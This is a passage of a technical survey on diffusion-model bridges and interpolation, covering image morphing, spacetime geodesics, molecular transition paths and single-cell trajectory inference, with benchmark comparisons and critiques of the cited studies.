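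Qi and colleagues tested their soft bridge on removing rain from photographs, enlarging small images and filling in missing regions. With random sampling, its FID was 14.21, 13.70 and 3.48 on the three tasks, compared with 17.65, 16.21 and 4.08 for UniDB and 18.14, 20.85 and 4.30 for GOUB, a bridge with a hard endpoint. To get the soft bridge's scores, they multiplied the learned part of the drift by a factor between 1.045 and 1.12, tuned for each task. Without this factor, its FIDs are 15.68, 33.78 and 3.86. Softening alone therefore seems to help with removing rain and filling in missing regions, but on enlargement the soft bridge without the factor is worse than both other models.

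The best results came with a final standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.11. The reference process in these experiments already drifts towards the given image and would end within about 0.12 of it without conditioning, so the best setting conditions it only lightly. In practice the sampler leaves out the final noise and starts from a fixed image. The starting points are therefore no more varied than before, so the benefit must come from better-behaved coefficients.

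Deterministic sampling again produced images closer to an average. On the rain task, it raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 32.94 to 35.06 but worsened the FID from 14.21 to 25.75.

### Mixing the noise behind two images

An ordinary diffusion model can morph one image into another without training on image pairs. The probability-flow equation runs in both directions, so a program can start from each image at τ = 0 and follow the equation to τ = 1 to find the noise that would have produced that image. This gives two noises, ε_a for the first image and ε_b for the second. Let u be the position along the morph, from 0 at the first image to 1 at the second. As u increases, the program gradually shifts the mixture from ε_a to ε_b, and it decodes each mixture into an image.

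Linear interpolation between two noises, (1 − u) ε_a + u ε_b, gives intermediate points that are too short. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models*, show that Gaussian noise in d dimensions lies almost entirely in a thin shell. For noise of standard deviation 1, the shell's radius is √d, and its thickness doesn't grow with d. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, so the norm of its noise averages about 111, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Two independent noises are nearly at right angles, so the point halfway between them has a norm of only about 78. This is about 46 standard deviations below the average, in a region that almost never appears in the network's training data at this noise level.

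If the data were Gaussian, the decoder would be a linear map. The halfway image would then differ from the dataset's average image by only 71% of the normal amount, so it would look washed out. Real data are not Gaussian, but the example suggests why linear mixtures tend to lose contrast.

Moving along the sphere fixes the norm. If θ is the angle between the two noises, the mixture is

[sin((1 − u)θ) ε_a + sin(uθ) ε_b] / sin θ

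This has the same form as the harmonic path, with θ in place of ω. For independent noises, θ is close to 90 degrees and the mixture is close to cos(πu/2) ε_a + sin(πu/2) ε_b, which has exactly the distribution of fresh noise. The choice of interpolation matters less for similar images whose noises point in similar directions. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear midpoint keeps 97% of the norm.

A correct norm makes the halfway image about as plausible as any other sample from the model, but doesn't make it a natural midpoint between the two endpoints. If the endpoint images are unrelated, the mixture is a typical noise sample with a correlation of 0.71 to each image's noise, and the decoder may turn it into something that resembles neither image.

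The morph can also jump. Suppose each image is a single number, and the data form two equal clusters centered near −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A deterministic flow in one dimension cannot change the order of points, so the decoder matches each percentile of the noise to the same percentile of the data. As the noise moves evenly from −1 to 1, the decoded value crosses the gap from −0.7 to 0.7 during less than 0.2% of that movement. A morph of a hundred frames would show one kind of image, then abruptly switch to the other. If there were a third cluster between them, the morph would have to pass through it.

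Kieu and colleagues tested a related use of noise called DDIB, which finds the noise behind a drawing with one diffusion model and decodes it with another trained on photographs. For shoes, the LPIPS distance from the true photograph was 0.45, compared with 0.02 for their bridge model. The two models evidently associate the same noise with different images. Although this tested translation rather than interpolation, it is a reason not to expect a position in noise space to have much meaning apart from the decoder.

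### Why the shortest path is a cross-fade

One could look for the shortest path in noise space instead of prescribing a curve, measuring length by how much the decoded image changes along the path. This works well for some older generative models. For diffusion models, however, Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* that this method always gives a plain cross-fade between the two images.

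Let D be the deterministic decoder, which turns noise into an image, and let γ(u) be a path in noise space from ε_a to ε_b. A small step along γ counts as long as the change it makes in the decoded image, so the length of the whole path is

length(γ) = ∫ |d/du D(γ(u))| du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1

This is the ordinary length of the decoded path in image space. No path between two images can be shorter than the straight line between them, which consists of the blends (1 − u) x_a + u x_b. Since D is invertible, each blend has a noise that decodes to it. These noises form a path of minimum length from ε_a to ε_b, and any other shortest path must decode to the same line.

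The last step fails for a variational autoencoder, which decodes each image from a code, a much shorter list of numbers. Most cross-fades have no code, so a shortest path has to bend to stay among the images the decoder can produce. A diffusion model has as many noise coordinates as image coordinates, and even a double exposure of a cat and a teapot has its own noise. That noise may be extremely improbable, but this definition of length ignores probability. For models that generate a compressed version of an image, the shortest path is a straight blend of the compressed versions, which need not be a blend of pixels.

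### Measuring distance by what the noise could hide

Karczewski and colleagues replace the deterministic decoder with the random one. A noised image x at time τ could have come from many clean images, and the denoising distribution p(x(0) | x, τ) gives the probability of each. They use the Fisher–Rao metric from statistics to measure the distance between two noised images by how much their denoising distributions differ. For a small step, the squared distance is twice the relative entropy between the denoising distributions before and after the step.

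At τ = 1 the metric is useless, because pure noise carries no information about the image and all the denoising distributions are the same. Karczewski and colleagues therefore let the noise level vary along the path. Each point on the path is a pair (x, τ), which they call a point in spacetime, and their shortest paths are geodesics in this space.

In a simple case, an image is a single number, and all values are equally plausible before the noised one is seen. The denoising distribution is then a Gaussian with some centre a and standard deviation b, and a small step has length √(da² + 2 db²) / b. Moving the centre from 0 to 10 with b fixed at 1 gives a path of length 10. The shortest path raises b to about 3.7, then lowers it to 1 again, and has length 5.6. For a gap of 100, it raises b to about 35 and has length 12. Karczewski and colleagues report the same pattern in images, where the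 path becomes noisier the less alike the two images are. They describe the path as adding just enough noise to erase the details of one image and then removing it to bring in those of the other.

For real images, the calculation works because the denoising distributions have a simple form. With the scale factors m and s of the noising formula, Bayes' rule gives

p(x(0) | x, τ) ∝ p(x(0)) exp[(m/s²) x · x(0) − (m²/2s²) |x(0)|²]

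so x and τ enter only through the two coefficients η = (m x/s², −m²/2s²). Let μ stand for the averages of x(0) and |x(0)|² under this distribution. The relative entropy between two neighbouring points, averaged over both directions, is then exactly half the product of the change in η and the change in μ. The network's prediction of the clean image supplies the first average, and the second needs one extra derivative calculation. An optimiser can therefore shorten the path without generating any images along the way. In the image experiments it adjusted a smooth curve for 200 steps, which took about six minutes per pair on an A100 graphics processor with the largest model.

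A clean image corresponds to b = 0, where distances become infinite, so the path has to start and end at versions of the images with some noise added. In these experiments, the noise at the endpoints had a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with about 0.5 for the data. The middle of the path is noisier still and represents a distribution of clean images, so denoising the halfway point to get a single picture gives only one of several possible results.

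The length of the path also serves as a distance between images. Karczewski and colleagues compared it with two standard measures on 20 random pairs from each of 10 ImageNet classes. Its correlation with LPIPS, which is meant to reflect human perception, was about −7%, which is indistinguishable from zero for 200 pairs. Its correlation with SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, was a moderate 53%. SSIM rises as images become more alike, so the positive sign makes sense only if they first converted SSIM into a distance. Both images in a pair presumably came from the same class, and a wider range of pairs might have given a stronger correlation.

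### Routes through high density

A path could also avoid implausible images by paying more to cross them. Karczewski and colleagues mention a method by Yu and colleagues (2025) that uses such an inverse-density metric. In its general form, a small step dx costs |dx| / p(x)^k, where k sets how strongly the path prefers dense regions. The Euler–Lagrange equation for the cheapest path is

γ″ = 2k (∇ log p · γ′) γ′ − k |γ′|² ∇ log p

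It contains the score but not the density, so it requires only a trained diffusion model. The path bends away from a straight line towards regions of higher density.

Some evidence supports trusting density, which helps to tell an image from a noisy state. During sampling, a diffusion model holds both a noisy state and a prediction of the clean image. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the prediction is more likely than the state. The prediction also looks better. On bedroom pictures, stopping after 54 of 79 network evaluations and returning the noisy state gave an FID of 85.8. Using one more evaluation to return the prediction instead lowered it to 11.4.

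Density is a poor guide among clean images, as the blank, blurred and cartoon-like results in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* showed. A path chosen for high density would therefore tend to remove the first image's texture, pass through smooth images and add the second image's texture at the end.

This pull can be strong for Gaussian data. The image with the highest density is the dataset average, while typical images, like noise, lie on a shell around it. The halfway blend of two independent images is closer to the average than either image, and its density is higher by a factor of e^(d/4), which is e³⁰⁷² for a 64 by 64 colour image. The density-seeking path passes even closer to the average than the cross-fade does, and in this model a larger k makes the middle of the morph blander.

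A better aim might be to keep the density close to that of the two given images. Spherical interpolation does this for the noise, but not necessarily for the decoded images, whose density also depends on how much the decoder stretches or compresses space at each point.

### What "natural" can mean

When a video model generates the frames between a closed door and an open one, its prior can be right or wrong about how doors open. A model of single images has no content time. It has learned which images are plausible, but not how one tends to turn into another. The order and pace of a morph therefore have to come from something else, such as the curve through noise space or the definition of distance.

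A morph can't always have frames that all look like real images and also change only a little from one frame to the next, though people might reasonably want both. In the example with two clusters, a path from one to the other must either cross the gap, where there are almost no real images, or jump over it. For a cat and a teapot, the choice may be between a sudden cut, a double exposure and a creature with a spout. An illustrator might prefer the creature, although a model trained on photographs would give it a very low probability.

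How much one frame differs from the next depends on the measure. Frames spaced evenly by the spacetime distance may not be evenly spaced by LPIPS, because the two correlate only weakly. If the pace of the morph is meant to look natural, the distance should be tested against viewers' judgments.

Some pairs of images have a true path between them, such as two photographs of a face taken ten years apart or of a statue taken from two sides. For these pairs, one can withhold real intermediate photographs from the model and check how close the morph comes to them. No such photographs exist for the cat and the teapot, so a "natural" morph can only mean one that people like or one that resembles the morphs artists have made.

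## Between two shapes of a molecule

Unlike a morph, a molecule's motion between two shapes follows from physics. Collisions with the surrounding water push its atoms at random, and the energy of each arrangement determines the forces on them. These collisions and forces define a reference process, and conditioning it on the two shapes gives a probability for every possible path between them. Researchers can therefore check a model's paths against a simulation instead of judging whether they look natural.

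Drawing paths from this conditional distribution is called transition path sampling. Waiting for a simulated molecule to change shape on its own is slow, because it spends nearly all its time jiggling around one stable shape. Lu, Stuart and Weber (2016), in *Gaussian approximations for transition paths in Brownian dynamics*, explain that these waits grow exponentially as the temperature falls, while the crossing takes only slightly longer. If the energy barrier is ten times the thermal energy, halving the temperature makes the wait about 22,000 times as long.

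Shooting methods avoid the wait by starting from a path that already connects the two shapes. They alter the molecule's state at one point on the path, simulate forwards and backwards from there, and accept or reject the new path by a rule that produces the correct distribution in the long run. Each attempt requires a simulation, and many attempts fail to connect the two shapes.

### The Onsager–Machlup action

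A common model of molecular motion is the overdamped Langevin equation

dX = F(X)/ζ dt + √(2D) dW

where F = −∇U is the force that comes from the energy U, and ζ is the friction. The diffusivity D equals θ/ζ, where θ is the thermal energy. Without fixed endpoints, the molecule visits each shape with a probability proportional to exp(−U/θ), which is the Boltzmann distribution.

As in the derivation of the h-transform, short steps are Gaussian, so a step u over a time δ has a negative log-probability of |u − Fδ/ζ|² / 4Dδ plus a constant. Expanding the square and adding up the steps gives the Onsager–Machlup action:

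S = Σ [ |u|² / 4Dδ + δ|F|² / 4Dζ² + δ ∇·F / 2ζ ]

A lower action means a more probable path. The first term favours short steps. The second favours small forces, which occur at the bottom of an energy valley and at the top of a pass. The third favours stable regions, where the forces around a point push the molecule back towards it and ∇·F is negative. The third term comes from the cross term in the square, after a correction for the roughness of random paths. The rest of the cross term adds up to the energy difference between the endpoints, which is the same for every path.

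Unlike the step and force terms, the stability term is not divided by D, so it matters little at low temperatures and many calculations leave it out.

### Forces from a trained model

*Action-Minimization Meets Generative Modeling* (Raja, Šípka et al., 2025) takes the forces from a diffusion model trained only on separate snapshots of molecules. Like an image model, this model has no content time. But if the snapshots follow the Boltzmann distribution, the score it learns is ∇ log p = F/θ, which is the force F divided by a constant θ. The Langevin equation then supplies the content time.

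To turn the model into a random process, Raja and colleagues hold the denoising time τ fixed at a low noise level. They remove a little noise with the network, add the same amount back, and repeat. For a small amount of noise β, one round changes the structure to

x_next = x + β ∇ log p(x, τ) + √(2β) z

with z a standard Gaussian. This is one step of a Langevin simulation whose drift is the score. Each round advances content time by a step while τ stays where it is. The ordinary sampling process would not serve, because it passes through very noisy states that are improbable as molecules.

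In principle τ = 0 gives the true forces, but the direction of the learned forces agreed best with the true ones at τ slightly above 0. The method also works with flow matching, since the learned velocity v determines the score, which is −[x + (1 − τ) v] / τ in the flow matching notation used earlier.

The search for a path goes as follows:

1. Add noise to both endpoints, draw a straight line between the noised structures, and denoise the points along it. This gives a first chain of structures.
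2. Compute the action of the whole chain, using the model's score for the forces.
3. Move every structure except the two endpoints slightly in the direction that lowers the action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the action stops falling.

The network doesn't change, and a graphics processor can handle all the structures in the chain at once. The stability term takes the most computation because it needs derivatives of the score. Raja and colleagues estimate it with a single random vector per structure, and leave it out for alanine dipeptide, four of their five proteins and all their tetrapeptides.

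### From a test surface to proteins

The first test was the Müller–Brown surface, a standard energy landscape with two coordinates and three valleys. Without the stability term, the optimised path went over the lowest barrier. With the term and a higher diffusivity D, it crossed a higher barrier, which Raja and colleagues consider consistent with stronger thermal motion. By contrast, 2,500 independent samples from the model all landed in the valleys. The training data helped, though, because it came from simulations started along a path that the same method had found using the true energy function.

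Raja and colleagues also estimated how often the molecule crosses. The rate is D times the Boltzmann average of |∇q|², where the committor q(x) is the probability that a molecule at x reaches the target shape before returning to the starting one. The committor resembles the h of the h-transform but has no fixed end time. They ran 100 simulations from points along the optimised paths, trained a network on the results to predict q, and obtained a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The true rate is about four times as high, at 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, but they point out that even the right order of magnitude is often hard to get. The paths supplied only the starting points for the simulations, and the calculation also used the exact energy function to weight the simulated states.

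Alanine dipeptide is a molecule of 22 atoms whose shape depends mainly on two dihedral angles, which measure the twist around a bond. Raja and colleagues report that their method took 10,000 score evaluations and 50 minutes per path, while two-way shooting took at least a billion force evaluations and 100 hours. Metadynamics, which pushes the molecule out of energy valleys it has already visited, took a million evaluations and 10 hours, and it requires the user to choose the important coordinates in advance. After further simulation to account for thermal motion, the energy barrier along one of the paths was about 6 kcal/mol, in line with their metadynamics result.

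These counts are not quite comparable, because Raja and colleagues count a whole batch of structures as one evaluation. Counting each of the 300 structures in the chain separately would give 3 million evaluations instead of 10,000. Raja and colleagues also describe 50,000 optimisation steps followed by about 21,000 more with a second optimiser, which is hard to reconcile with 10,000 evaluations per path unless several paths shared each batch.

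For proteins, they used models that represent each amino acid by a single point, and compared the paths with very long simulations of five small proteins that fold quickly. They grouped the simulated shapes of each protein into 20 states and measured how often it moved from one state to another. The generated paths were more likely to use only possible transitions than paths from shorter stretches of simulation, up to 100 microseconds long. Their transitions were also more probable on average, which could mean that the method leaves out the less probable moves that real paths also make.

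The timing was also far from realistic. Most generated paths lasted around 0.2 picoseconds, while the reference paths lasted 4 nanoseconds, about 20,000 times as long. Raja and colleagues chose the time step that gave the best scores, and explain that the optimised paths skip most of the small fluctuations of a real simulation. The results are therefore better evidence of which states a protein passes through than of how long it takes.

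A harder test removed most of the transition region from the training data. For three of the proteins, Raja and colleagues deleted 99% of the structures with a committor between 0.1 and 0.9 and retrained the model. The new paths looked similar to the old ones and still went through the expected regions. How severe this test was depends on the protein:

| Protein | Share of all data removed | Transition region's share of what was left |
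|---|---|---|
| Chignolin | 1.4% | 0.014% |
| Trp-cage | 68% | 2% |
| BBA | 85% | 6% |

The last column follows from the reported removals. The training data for BBA still included plenty of intermediate structures. Chignolin is better evidence because only about one in 7,000 of its training structures came from the transition region. None of the three cases tests a region that is entirely missing from the training data.

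In the last experiment, Raja and colleagues trained one flow matching model on about 3,000 sequences of tetrapeptides, which are chains of four amino acids. They then generated 16 paths for each of 100 sequences that were not in the training data, choosing endpoints between which transitions were rare but possible. The paths scored about as well as simulations of 50 to 100 nanoseconds. This is good evidence that a model can apply what it has learned about forces to new molecules, at least to small ones of the same kind.

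### The spacetime comparison

Karczewski and colleagues apply their spacetime geodesics to alanine dipeptide as well. Each point (x, τ) on the geodesic stands for a distribution of clean structures. For Boltzmann data with θ = 1, this is again a Boltzmann distribution, with energy

U(x(0)) + (m² / 2s²) |x(0) − x/m|²

where m and s are the scale factors of the noising formula. The added term acts like a spring that pulls the molecule towards x/m, and the spring is weaker where the geodesic is noisier. A simulation starts at the first shape, takes 128 steps at each of 128 points along the geodesic, and so moves gradually to the second.

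They compared these paths with those from two kinds of shooting and from the method in *Doob's Lagrangian* (2024), which approximates the h-transform by optimisation. It represents the molecule's position at each moment with a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, that matches the endpoints by construction, and adjusts that distribution to fit the conditioned process. Training needs no simulated paths. The paper reports accuracy comparable to shooting with less computation. The limitations it lists are that every path has the same duration and that each end state has to be a point with a little Gaussian noise.

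For each method, Karczewski and colleagues generated 1,000 paths and averaged the highest energy along each one:

| Method | Mean highest energy | Energy evaluations for 1,000 paths |
|---|---|---|
| Spacetime geodesic | 37.36 ± 0.60 | 16 million, plus 16 million for training data |
| Shooting, fixed length | 42.54 ± 7.42 | 1.29 billion |
| Shooting, variable length | 58.11 ± 18.51 | 21 million |
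| Doob's Lagrangian | 66.24 ± 1.01 | 38.4 million |

No path can score better than 36.42, the energy at the top of the lowest pass, so the geodesic method is very close to optimal. However, the problem is much smaller than modeling all 22 atoms of the molecule, because the energy function is a small neural network that takes only the two dihedral angles as input.

The result for Doob's Lagrangian is weak evidence of how well the method can perform. Its paths were nearly identical, and Karczewski and colleagues say that their results were significantly worse than the published ones. They tried many settings, several of which failed or gave straight lines that ignored the energy. The method's developers acknowledged their question but had no advice on fixing the problem.

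Karczewski and colleagues left out the action-based method of Raja and colleagues because the released code did not include the alanine dipeptide experiments and a request for the missing code went unanswered. There is therefore no direct comparison between the two methods that use diffusion models.

The table also casts doubt on Raja and colleagues' figure of at least a billion evaluations per path for shooting, which they took from *Doob's Lagrangian*. Karczewski and colleagues, using paths from the code released with that paper, count 1.29 billion evaluations for 1,000 paths, or about 1.3 million per path. One of the two groups has probably confused the number of evaluations for one path with the number for a thousand. If the lower figure is right, the action-based method needs about 130 times fewer evaluations than shooting, not 100,000 times fewer, even before allowing for batches.

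### Is the lowest crossing the best one?

Heat pushes real molecules up the sides of a pass, so they do not all cross at its lowest point. If the sides are roughly parabolic, this adds on average half the thermal energy θ for every coordinate at right angles to the path. The two-angle problem has one such coordinate. The full molecule has 66 coordinates, of which six only move or turn it as a whole and one runs along the path. The remaining 59 add about 30 θ. The highest energy along a jiggling path is higher still, since it is the largest of many fluctuating values.

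A set of paths that all cross very near the lowest point therefore has energies that are too low and too uniform to be a fair sample. Shooting produces the right distribution if it runs for long enough, so its higher and more varied energies could be closer to the truth than the geodesic's, despite the geodesic's near-perfect score. A simulation run at too low a temperature would also score better on this measure.

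The highest energy is a sensible score for finding the lowest pass, which chemists often want to know. For path sampling, comparing the whole distribution of crossing energies with that of a long simulation would be better. The paths' duration also matters, and the geodesic method sets it by the number of steps it takes at each point.

### Most probable and typical paths

A more basic objection to minimising the action is that the path with the lowest action is the most probable one only in a special sense. Lu and colleagues consider thin tubes of equal width around two smooth paths with the same endpoints and actions S₁ and S₂. As the tubes shrink, the ratio of the probability of staying inside the first to that of staying inside the second approaches exp(S₂ − S₁). *Geometric Methods for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2026) stresses that this result concerns neighbourhoods of curves, and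 that the most probable curve is a single deterministic object, unlike a Schrödinger bridge.

A thin tube around one path leaves out the other paths in the same channel. Suppose two channels lead from one shape to the other, with the same forces along their length. The walls push the molecule back to the centre line at a rate k, and the trip takes time T, with kT equal to 2 in the wide channel and 12 in the narrow one. On the centre line, the stability term contributes −kT/2 to the action, so the action is lower by 5 in the narrow channel, and a thin tube there is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as an equally thin tube in the wide channel. But the walls only push sideways, so if equal numbers of molecules enter the two channels, equal numbers travel along them. The tube in the narrow channel is more probable because paths there are packed more tightly around the centre line.

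The lowest-action path can run through a different channel from the one most paths take. In *Diffusivity dependence of the transition path ensemble* (2022), Kikuchi, Adhikari and Kappler studied a particle in a ring-shaped valley, with its endpoints on opposite sides and one half of the ring narrower than the other. They sampled 100 million paths for each combination of temperature and duration. In one case, with a thermal energy of only 1% of the valley's depth, the lowest-action path ran through the narrow half, while most sampled paths went through the wide half.

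The lowest-action path can take the wrong route even when the barrier there is clearly higher. *Pinned Brownian Bridges in the Continuous-Time Limit* (Malsom and Pinski, 2017) gives an example in which the narrow channel has a barrier about 42% higher than the wide one. Direct simulation confirmed that the particle is more likely to cross the lower barrier, but the lowest-action path crossed the higher one. That path also lingered at two points that don't match any feature of the energy landscape.

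*Transition paths in molecules at finite temperature* (Pinski and Stuart, 2010) had already reported similar effects. In a landscape with two valleys of almost equal depth, the lowest-action path spent nearly all its time in the slightly deeper one, although a real particle would divide its time about equally. In another landscape, the path spent most of its time at the top of a pass. Lowering the temperature does not always remove these effects. *Γ-Limit for Transition Paths of Maximal Probability* (2011) analyses the limit in which the duration grows in inverse proportion to the falling temperature, and Lu and colleagues note that the unphysical behaviour survives in that limit.

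Even in a single channel, the lowest-action path is far from typical. With the square left unexpanded, the action of a simulated path is half the sum of the squared random numbers that drove it. For 1,000 steps in one dimension, this is about 500, give or take 22, wherever the path goes. A smooth path needs almost no random pushes and has a much lower action. Malsom and Pinski simulated a million short paths, of which 0.26% crossed a barrier, and could not tell the crossing paths from the others by their action. Crossings are rare because few sequences of random pushes carry a path over the barrier, and the action of an individual path doesn't measure how few there are.

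Researchers disagree about what to do. Malsom and Pinski advise against using the continuous-time form of the action in path-finding programs. Kikuchi and colleagues keep the lowest-action path in each channel but multiply its probability by a factor that accounts for how widely other paths spread around it. At low temperatures, this correction reproduced their sampled results well. Lu and colleagues fit a Gaussian distribution over paths, choosing its centre and spread together. These remedies seem reasonable if the temperature is low and one already knows all the important channels, which is difficult for a large molecule.

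The objection applies differently to Raja and colleagues' various experiments. Most of their molecular runs leave out the stability term, which avoids its bias towards narrow channels but means they don't account for channel width at all. The Müller–Brown runs with a raised diffusivity include the term, so part of the shift to a higher barrier might be an artefact. Counting crossings in direct simulations at the same temperature would settle this. The short durations are also a concern, since Pinski and Stuart found that the lowest-action path over a short time is mostly a simple geometric connection that the energy barely affects.

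Raja and colleagues acknowledge that their method, unlike shooting, does not provably sample the full distribution of paths. Its paths vary because the first guess is randomly noised and denoised, so the share of generated paths in a channel need not match the share of molecules that use it. They suggest running ordinary simulations from points along the optimised paths, as they did for the Müller–Brown rate. The method seems best used this way, to find plausible routes with little computation before using simulations to estimate how often molecules take them.

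### Keeping a path out of a region

Karczewski and colleagues also show that a spacetime geodesic can go around a region that the user wants to avoid. They add a penalty along the whole geodesic, a form of running cost, and minimise

E(γ) + λ ∫ h(γ(u)) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1

while keeping the endpoints fixed. Here E(γ) is the geodesic's energy in the geometric sense, which is half the integral of its squared speed, and λ sets the weight of the penalty h.

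A noisy point z* in spacetime defines the forbidden region. The clean structures that could have produced z* form a distribution, which widens as the noise increases. In the experiment, its standard deviation is about 0.14 radians, or 8 degrees, in each angle if the energy is roughly constant there. The penalty h falls as the relative entropy between this distribution and the one at γ(u) rises, so it favors a geodesic whose distributions differ from the one at z*.

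Adding noise to the geodesic can reduce this penalty even if the geodesic still runs straight through the region, because noise spreads out its distribution of structures, which also raises the relative entropy. Karczewski and colleagues therefore add a second penalty on high noise levels. With both penalties, the geodesic bends around the region, and the simulated paths they plot follow it.

This demonstration uses one region and two angles, and the method does not guarantee that a path stays out of the region. Because the penalty is finite, the geodesic can still cross the region if the detour around it is long enough. The blob also has no sharp edge, so there is no exact point at which a path enters it. The penalty acts only on the geodesic. The molecule is then simulated with random noise around the geodesic, and nothing in that simulation keeps it out of the region. Karczewski and colleagues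 do not report how many of their paths entered it.

The penalty also doesn't give the distribution of real paths that happen to avoid the region. One could get that distribution by sampling paths correctly, for example by shooting, and discarding every path that enters the region. The remaining paths would be outside the region at every recorded step, though a molecule could still cut across a corner between two steps. As with the rarely used corridor, this would be very slow if nearly all real paths go through the region.

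## Between two days in a population of cells

For molecules, physics provides a reference process, and long simulations provide real paths for comparison. Biologists who study how cells develop have neither. They can measure the activity of thousands of genes in a single cell by sequencing its RNA, but this destroys the cell, so a time course is a series of snapshots of a population, each made up of different cells. Trajectory inference is the task of working out how cells changed from one snapshot to the next. The endpoints are two whole populations, and the path between them is everything that happened in the intervening days.

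### What the snapshots leave open

Snapshots don't show which early cell would have become which later one (the coupling) or the route between the two. *PACE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the snapshots determine neither.

More frequent snapshots would not fully solve the problem. *Neural Wasserstein Splines* (Banerjee, Lee and Moosmüller, 2026) gives the example of a round Gaussian cloud of points that either stands still or rotates about its centre. The distribution of points is the same in both cases at every moment, so we could not tell them apart even with a continuous record of the population.

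Dividing cells raise this problem in practice because they repeat the same cycle of gene activity. If they are spread evenly around the cycle, the population looks constant while every cell is changing. An uneven spread would reveal the motion, but not always its speed or direction. With one snapshot a day, a quarter turn per day looks the same as one and a quarter turns, or as three quarters of a turn in the opposite direction.

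Cells also multiply and die. Suppose half the cells are of type A and half of type B on one day, and 80% are of type A on the next. Maybe 60% of the B cells turned into A cells, or maybe none did, and every A cell divided twice while the B cells did not divide. Yu and colleagues mention a case from the reprogramming of mouse cells, where matching the snapshots without allowing for growth can pair dying cells with a rapidly expanding population of stem cells.

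A model can therefore fill in the interior only by adding an assumption about how cells move.

### Withholding a measured day

Nobody can follow a single cell through sequencing, but biologists can measure the population at intermediate times. To test a model, researchers remove one measured day from the data, train the model on the other days, and compare its prediction for the missing population with the real cells. They repeat this for every day except the first and last.

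Three datasets are common in this work. One has about 16,000 cells from five time points over 25 days, taken from embryoid bodies, which are clumps of human stem cells that develop into many cell types. The other two, named CITE-seq and Multiome after the measuring techniques, each have over 30,000 cells from four time points over seven days. Researchers usually compress each cell's gene activity to a few numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the cells vary most.

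The usual score is the 1-Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the average distance the predicted cells must move to coincide with the real ones under the best possible matching. Lower scores are better. If the predicted cells are at 0 and 10 and the real ones at 1 and 12, the best matching moves them by 1 and 2, so the distance is 1.5.

von Bassewitz, Pervez and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explicit Single-Cell Dynamics Using ODE Representations*, compare many methods on these datasets, using five principal components. A selection of their scores:

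| Method | Main assumption | CITE-seq | Embryoid body | Multiome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-CFM | random pairs, straight paths | 0.965 | 0.872 | 1.085 |
| OT-CFM | closest pairs, straight paths | 0.882 | 0.790 | 0.937 |
| [SF]²M-Exact | closest pairs, noisy paths | 0.920 | 0.793 | 0.933 |
| DeepRUOT | noise, growth and death | 0.845 | 0.776 | 0.919 |
| Metric Flow Matching | closest pairs, paths near the data | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.890 |
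| Cell-MNN | no pairs, locally linear motion | 0.791 | 0.690 | 0.742 |
| Plain interpolation | closest pairs, no training | 0.821 | 0.749 | 0.830 |

### Pairs, noise and growth

OT-CFM is a flow matching model in which content time replaces denoising time. Its coupling comes from optimal transport, which pairs the cells of one day with those of the next to minimize the total squared distance between paired cells. This amounts to assuming that cells change as little as the snapshots allow. The model then learns the velocities along straight lines between paired cells.

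If the cloud of cells is the same on both days, pairing cells at random shrinks the cloud halfway between them, just as averaging two unrelated noises did for images. Optimal transport pairs each cell with one at the same position, which leaves the cloud unchanged. On the real data, optimal transport lowers the score by 9% to 14%.

Schrödinger bridges add randomness to the paths between cells. *Simulation-Free Schrödinger Bridges via Score and Flow Matching* (Tong, Atanackovic and colleagues, 2023) builds them by connecting paired cells with Brownian bridges. In theory, the pairing should be looser than in plain optimal transport, since a noisy path can end some distance from the nearest cell. The version with this looser pairing scores 1.054, 1.198 and 1.098 on the three datasets, clearly worse than the version in the table, which keeps the closest pairs.

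The poor scores could come from the amount of noise or the approximations in training, and probably not from Schrödinger bridges as such. For two identical Gaussian clouds with standard deviation 1 and a noise scale of σ = 1, the exact bridge raises the variance at the halfway point by only 6%, because the noise along the paths slightly more than offsets the shrinkage from looser pairing. Wasserstein Lagrangian Flows, a family of methods, allow a closer comparison because they have versions with and without noise. The scores of these versions differ by at most 0.005 on all three datasets, according to Kapuśniak, Potaptchik and colleagues (2024), in *Metric Flow Matching for Smooth Interpolations on the Data Manifold*.

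A third version of the same family lets cells multiply and die. It scores 0.733 on CITE-seq, 0.738 on the embryoid bodies and 0.911 on Multiome, compared with 0.802, 0.742 and 0.949 for the version with neither noise nor growth. So allowing for growth seems to help on CITE-seq and perhaps on Multiome, but hardly on the embryoid bodies.

### Paths that stay near the data

A straight line between two cells may pass through combinations of gene activity that no living cell has. Kapuśniak and colleagues bend the paths to avoid this. They write the path between paired cells x₀ and x₁ as

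x(t) = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁ + t(1 − t) φ(x₀, x₁, t)

where φ is a neural network. The factor t(1 − t) is zero at both ends, so φ can change only the interior. They train it to minimise the average of

Σ vᵢ² / (hᵢ(x) + ε)

where vᵢ is the velocity in coordinate i, hᵢ(x) is large where there are many measured cells nearby, and ε is a small constant. Moving through empty regions is therefore expensive. A flow model then learns the velocities of the bent paths.

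On simulated points moving along an arch, where the true motion is known, this lowered the distance at the halfway point from 0.608 to 0.081. On real cells, the improvement over OT-CFM is much smaller, at 18% on CITE-seq, 10% on the embryoid bodies and 5% on Multiome. Bending the paths also helps less than choosing good pairs. Bent paths between random pairs score 0.916, 0.822 and 1.053, worse on every dataset than straight paths between the closest pairs.

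The measured cells that attract the paths come from the days on either side of the gap. If cells pass through a short-lived state that neither day's sample contains, this attraction pulls the paths away from the correct route.

The harmonic least-action paths of Du and colleagues bend for a different reason. They keep the optimal-transport pairs but swing outwards from zero, more strongly as the frequency ω increases. Du and colleagues retrained every model themselves, so their scores are comparable only with one another:

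| Frequency | CITE-seq | Embryoid body | Multiome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 0.001 (almost straight) | 0.899 | 0.952 | 1.071 |
| ω = 1 | 0.965 | 0.991 | 1.156 |
| ω = π/2 | 1.237 | 1.335 | 1.494 |

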